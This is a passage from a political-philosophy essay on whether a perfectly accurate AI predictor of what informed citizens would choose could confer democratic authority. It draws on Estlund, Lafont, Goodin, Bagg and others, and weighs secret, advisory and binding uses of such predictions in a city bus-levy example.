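This is a better model for the predictor, but the doctor can't ask her patient anything, while a government can ask Dale. If the patient were awake and refused, she couldn't go ahead just because he would have agreed if he had known more about medicine. Dworkin's case also relies on what the man himself wanted at the time, not on what he would have wanted if he had been better informed.

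A prediction can't bind Dale the way a promise would, but neither can an election. If he votes against the tax and loses, he is normally expected to respect the result even though he never agreed to it. Fox (2014) argues in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* that theorists after Dworkin concentrated on using hypothetical consent to justify principles and avoided the question of how those principles bind anyone. Anyone who supports replacing actual reflection with a correct prediction has to answer that question.

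### Authority without consent

The philosopher David Estlund doesn't think that being right is enough to give someone the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", which is to infer that people have a right to rule because they know what should be done. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat us, he says, comes mainly from our consent.

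Most people have never consented to their government. Estlund argues that it can still have authority over them if refusing consent would have been wrong. For example, if a group of people devised a good jury system in a society with no criminal courts, Estlund thinks it would be wrong not to consent to the system's authority, so the system would bind people as if they had consented.

A jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner just because he privately believes the jury got it wrong. Part of the reason is that trials are fairly good at finding out who is guilty. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, we could make decisions by flipping a coin.

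The predictor would be much more accurate than a jury, but Estlund also requires that people with any reasonable point of view could accept the procedure. In *Making truth safe for democracy*, he asks, "Who will know the knowers?" Dale would have no way to check even a correct prediction, since the month of thinking it describes never takes place. Reasonable people could doubt the predictor, and on Estlund's account their doubts could deprive it of authority even if it were perfect.

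This objection would be much weaker if everyone also knew that the predictor was perfect. But even if everyone knew that a machine could predict without error what a jury would decide after hearing all the evidence, most people would probably still object to sending someone to prison without a trial. The accused would have had no chance to answer the charges in front of people who had to listen. It is less clear that Estlund can explain this second objection, because he puts so much weight on how well trials find the truth.

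### Deferring to a better-informed self

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to institutions that expect citizens to defer blindly to people who did the thinking for them. She defines blind deference as deferring to someone when you have no reason to expect their decisions to match those you would make if you thought about the issue with the relevant information. Choosing a representative by tossing a coin is blind in this sense. So is voting for whatever a divided mini-public recommends, because you have no more reason to think that its majority shares your values than that its minority does.

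If Dale knew that a predictor was perfectly accurate, he would have the best possible reason to expect its answer to match his own informed view. Lafont accepts that people can defer on subjects they know nothing about if they have reason to expect such a match. By her definition, following the predictor would therefore be less blind than following a mini-public, and probably less blind than voting for most politicians.

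But the state would act on the majority's predicted view, which may differ from Dale's. If he would have opposed the tax and most people would have supported it, he has to live with a decision he wouldn't endorse. Elections also have losers, but Lafont thinks the majority owes them reasons that address their concerns, which a count of predicted votes doesn't provide. She compares this duty to that of a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if the mother is entirely right, she should answer his objections so that he can come to follow the rule of his own accord.

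Lafont also argues that nobody else can make a conclusion your own. Suppose you learn only that gene editing of human embryos is permissible. You don't know whether this is because the editing is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks, so you can't tell what else you should believe. If Dale learns only that he would keep the tax, he can't tell whether this is because schools need the money or because rich people should pay more. Only the second reason would also support a tax on the rich to pay for roads.

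The predictor could also give Dale his reasons, but he would then have to work out how they fit with his other beliefs, which is a large part of the reflection the predictor was meant to spare him.

The philosopher Robert Goodin thinks Lafont is too critical of deference. *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (Goodin 2020) argues that deference isn't blind if you use your own judgment to decide whom to follow. Goodin gives the example of a deliberative poll before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants arrived opposed to letting parliament choose the president, but came to prefer this to a direct election. They had realized that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party hack. Goodin thinks people who watched a television report on the poll could reasonably have changed their minds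 too.

He adds that viewers should look at what happened to participants who started out agreeing with them and infer how their own views might have changed, rather than simply adopt the majority's view. A perfect predictor would make this inference unnecessary.

Goodin says, however, that his defence doesn't justify demanding deference from people who don't accept the reasoning behind it. If Dale decides to trust the predictor, its answer can reasonably settle how he votes, but its authority comes from the decision he actually made. The predictor's accuracy gives him a good reason to trust it, but doesn't replace that decision.

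### Deliberation within

Goodin's earlier work may seem to support going further. Millions of people in a large country can't all discuss an issue with each other, so Goodin proposed in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), and later in the book *Reflective Democracy*, that much of the discussion could take place inside people's heads. People would imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about, and ask what those people would say about a proposal. The Australian jurors who changed their minds mostly before their formal discussion are some evidence that this can work, and Goodin and Niemeyer think similar reflection could be encouraged in mass politics.

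Even if Ruth can replace a conversation with a business owner by imagining one, it doesn't follow that a prediction can replace her thinking. When she imagines the conversation, she still has to decide for herself whether the business owner has a point, and she may change her mind as a result. She does none of this if her thinking is only predicted.

Goodin's idea does suggest a good use for the predictor, because people often imagine their opponents inaccurately. Ruth might picture a greedy business owner who only wants to pay less tax, when a real one would be worried about having to lay people off. The predictor could show her what real business owners would say and leave the response to her.

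### Sacrifices and having a say

Yankelovich's claim that people accept sacrifices only if they have a say in them is too strong if taken literally. Most people pay taxes that became law before they could vote, often without much resentment. It is more plausible that having a say makes a sacrifice easier to accept.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hearing from other people can also help. In the experiment, an AI system interviewed people about their lives and their views on work-related policies, such as a higher minimum wage. A display then showed how strongly each interviewee probably supported a policy, along with recordings of interviewees describing their experiences. In a randomized trial with 181 online workers, every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored the display saw the decisions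 as more legitimate and reported more trust.

So people may accept a loss more readily when they hear from those on the other side, even if this doesn't change the result. The display relied partly on predictions, which is encouraging for supporters of the predictor. But it also included real people's voices, and participants paid nothing when they lost. Someone who faces a new monthly bill might find the loss harder to accept.

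Predicted reflection may also fail to win acceptance. The predictor estimates what Dale would conclude after a month of thought, but Dale gets the bill without having had that month. The older Americans who rejected the 1988 catastrophic care law might have accepted its premiums if they had studied it, but they hadn't. A government could use a second predictor to estimate how people will react as they are. That would help it avoid a revolt, but the estimate would no longer be of what people would choose with an adequate understanding.

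Lechterman imagines an AI ruler that makes better decisions than any democracy. People who value democracy only for its results would then have a duty to hand over power. Lechterman doubts that an appeal to social equality would justify keeping democracy either, since a machine wouldn't live among us as a privileged ruler. A remaining objection is that people could reasonably feel alienated from a society whose policies didn't come from their own agency. Lechterman finds it unclear how much this matters, and thinks many people might give up that agency in return for much less injustice.

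### Mistakes and power

Even if the predictor never makes a mistake, people still have reason to challenge how it is used, because somebody has to choose the question, list the alternatives, and decide how much understanding is adequate. If a city asks only whether residents would accept an $8 monthly levy to pay for free buses, it will not find out that they would rather charge drivers.

Well-informed citizens can also reach conclusions that turn out badly. Ruth would notice if the school money never arrived, but if nobody in the state had thought about the tax, nobody would have been relying on that money. A supporter of the predictor could suggest running it again every year with the latest facts, which would solve the problem if whoever controls the predictor wants to know the answer.

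Revel and Pénigaud think citizens should be able to see how their input produces a result. Anyone can understand an ordinary election, in which each person has one vote and officials count the votes. An AI system is much harder to follow, and it can't take moral responsibility for its output as an official can. They also ask who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considered superintelligent.

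The political scientist Samuel Bagg is even more concerned with control. Epistemic defenders of democracy often argue that a large group of citizens is wiser than any small one. In *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), Bagg finds this unconvincing, partly because clever experts could gather whatever wisdom the public has without holding elections. The perfect predictor would let them do this. Bagg thinks competitive elections and universal suffrage are valuable because they deny elites power that would make it easier for them to entrench themselves and capture the state.

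Bagg was replying to proposals such as Brennan's, but the argument also applies to the predictor. People who controlled it could ask only the questions that suited them, or lie about its answers. An election is harder to falsify when rival parties can watch the ballots being counted. Voters can also remove a government for reasons no one thought to ask the predictor about.

This gives people who value democracy for its results a better reply to Lechterman. The reply would lose most of its force if those in control were always honest and public-spirited, though the machine's accuracy is no reason to assume they would be. Dahl's warning about corrupt guardians has the same limit, but Lafont's objections do not.

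### When the prediction binds in secret

The objections lead to different conclusions depending on how a government uses the prediction. Suppose the prediction is that 58 percent of a city's 200,000 adults would support free buses and the levy if they understood the plan adequately.

In the first version of the case, a secret rule requires the council to enact whatever the machine reports. Residents think the councillors are deciding, and Dale gets a bill. He can't have any reason to trust a predictor he has never heard of, so this is blind deference even by Lafont's fairly permissive definition. He also can't challenge the question the council asked. If an engineer changed the result from 48 percent to 58, residents couldn't find out.

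The case is different if a council sees the same figure in private, considers it alongside the budget, and votes for the levy under its members' own names. The prediction is then evidence that councillors can weigh and set aside, like the private polls politicians read all the time. They need good grounds for believing it, and publishing it would let others check those grounds, but it doesn't need residents' consent because the councillors are responsible for the decision. Under the secret rule, the prediction is itself the decision, and the people who appear responsible cannot change it.

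### When citizens may reject it

In the second version, the council publishes the prediction and gives residents two months to vote on the plan. The prediction is now a proposal, which takes effect unless they reject it.

Residents must have a real chance to judge a proposal, however accurate it is. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that affected communities should get a simulation's results in plain language, a clear account of what the model can't capture, and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation before it informs policy. They should also help design the simulation, for example by choosing which outcomes to measure. In the bus case, residents might then have added the option of charging drivers.

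According to *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a citizen who can work out why a system showed her particular arguments exercises judgment, while one who can't merely receives a service. The council could show each resident the prediction about her, the reasons behind it and the best case against it, along with the rules it used to choose them. Fulay and colleagues built a simple version of this into their display, with a control that let people correct the system's estimate of their position.

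Publishing the prediction could also distort the vote. Lafont worries that a mini-public's recommendation might win 80 percent of the vote in a referendum instead of 65 because people with no view of their own followed it. This would make opponents of the recommendation look far more isolated than they were. The council could limit the problem by asking residents what they think before showing them the predictions made about them, and publishing both sets of answers.

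The council must also decide what to do about people who don't vote. Suppose 50,000 residents take part, with 23,000 in favour of the plan and 27,000 against. On an ordinary count, the plan fails. But the council could fill in the other 150,000 votes with predictions. If 60 percent of those residents would support the plan, the predictions add 90,000 votes in favour and 60,000 against, and the plan passes with 56.5 percent.

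This rule includes Dale, who was at work. But it also means that the prediction has determined the votes of three-quarters of the city instead of serving as a proposal, and those votes have overturned the result among people who took part.

A better rule would fill in votes only for residents who had asked for this and could cancel at any time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a digital proxy votes on your behalf and knows your preferences at least as well as you do. It warns against letting such proxies erode our democratic instincts, which seems a danger if most people sign up once and never think about politics again. Still, Dale would at least have chosen to rely on the proxy, even if signing up took him only five minutes.

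### When citizens do reject it

In the third version, residents see the prediction and the reasons for it, nearly everyone votes, and 56 percent of all adults reject the plan. Since the predictor is perfect, it would have predicted this rejection if they had voted with an adequate understanding. Many of them must therefore have misunderstood the plan or not given it enough thought.

This case is the clearest test of the replacement argument. If authority comes only from what citizens would choose with an adequate understanding, the council should treat the vote as a mistake, accept the machine's prediction as the correction, and impose the levy on a majority that has just refused it.

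The council should respect the vote, even though the voters are mistaken about what they would choose on reflection. They are like the patient who is awake and refuses treatment. The council can tell the voters that they would probably change their minds, and why, but they haven't authorized the council to act for the people they would become. Goodin's defence of deference doesn't justify overriding the vote either, because these residents have declined to defer. The first premise is therefore incomplete. What citizens would choose on reflection can be a strong reason for a policy, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to override what they did choose.

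If the council respects the vote, people who can't afford the bus fare will go on missing work, even though an informed majority would have helped them. The council can treat the prediction as evidence that the plan deserves a second vote, and give residents paid time to study the plan first. A court might be justified in overturning a majority's choice that would violate people's rights. But its reason would be those rights, and would still apply if the predictor had found that an informed majority agreed with the violation.

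Another practical reason to let the rejection stand is that nobody could be certain a real predictor was perfect. If most people studied its reasons and still disagreed, their disagreement would be some of the best evidence that it was wrong, and a government that always sided with the predictor would ignore that evidence.

The case for treating a prediction as the decision is strongest when there is no time to ask anyone, as with Dworkin's unconscious patient. Suppose a river is about to burst its banks at three in the morning, and officials can save the city centre only by flooding nearby farms. If the predictor shows that residents, including most of the farmers, would choose to flood the farms and compensate their owners, the officials would have good reason to act on it, though they would still have to explain the decision to the farmers afterwards.
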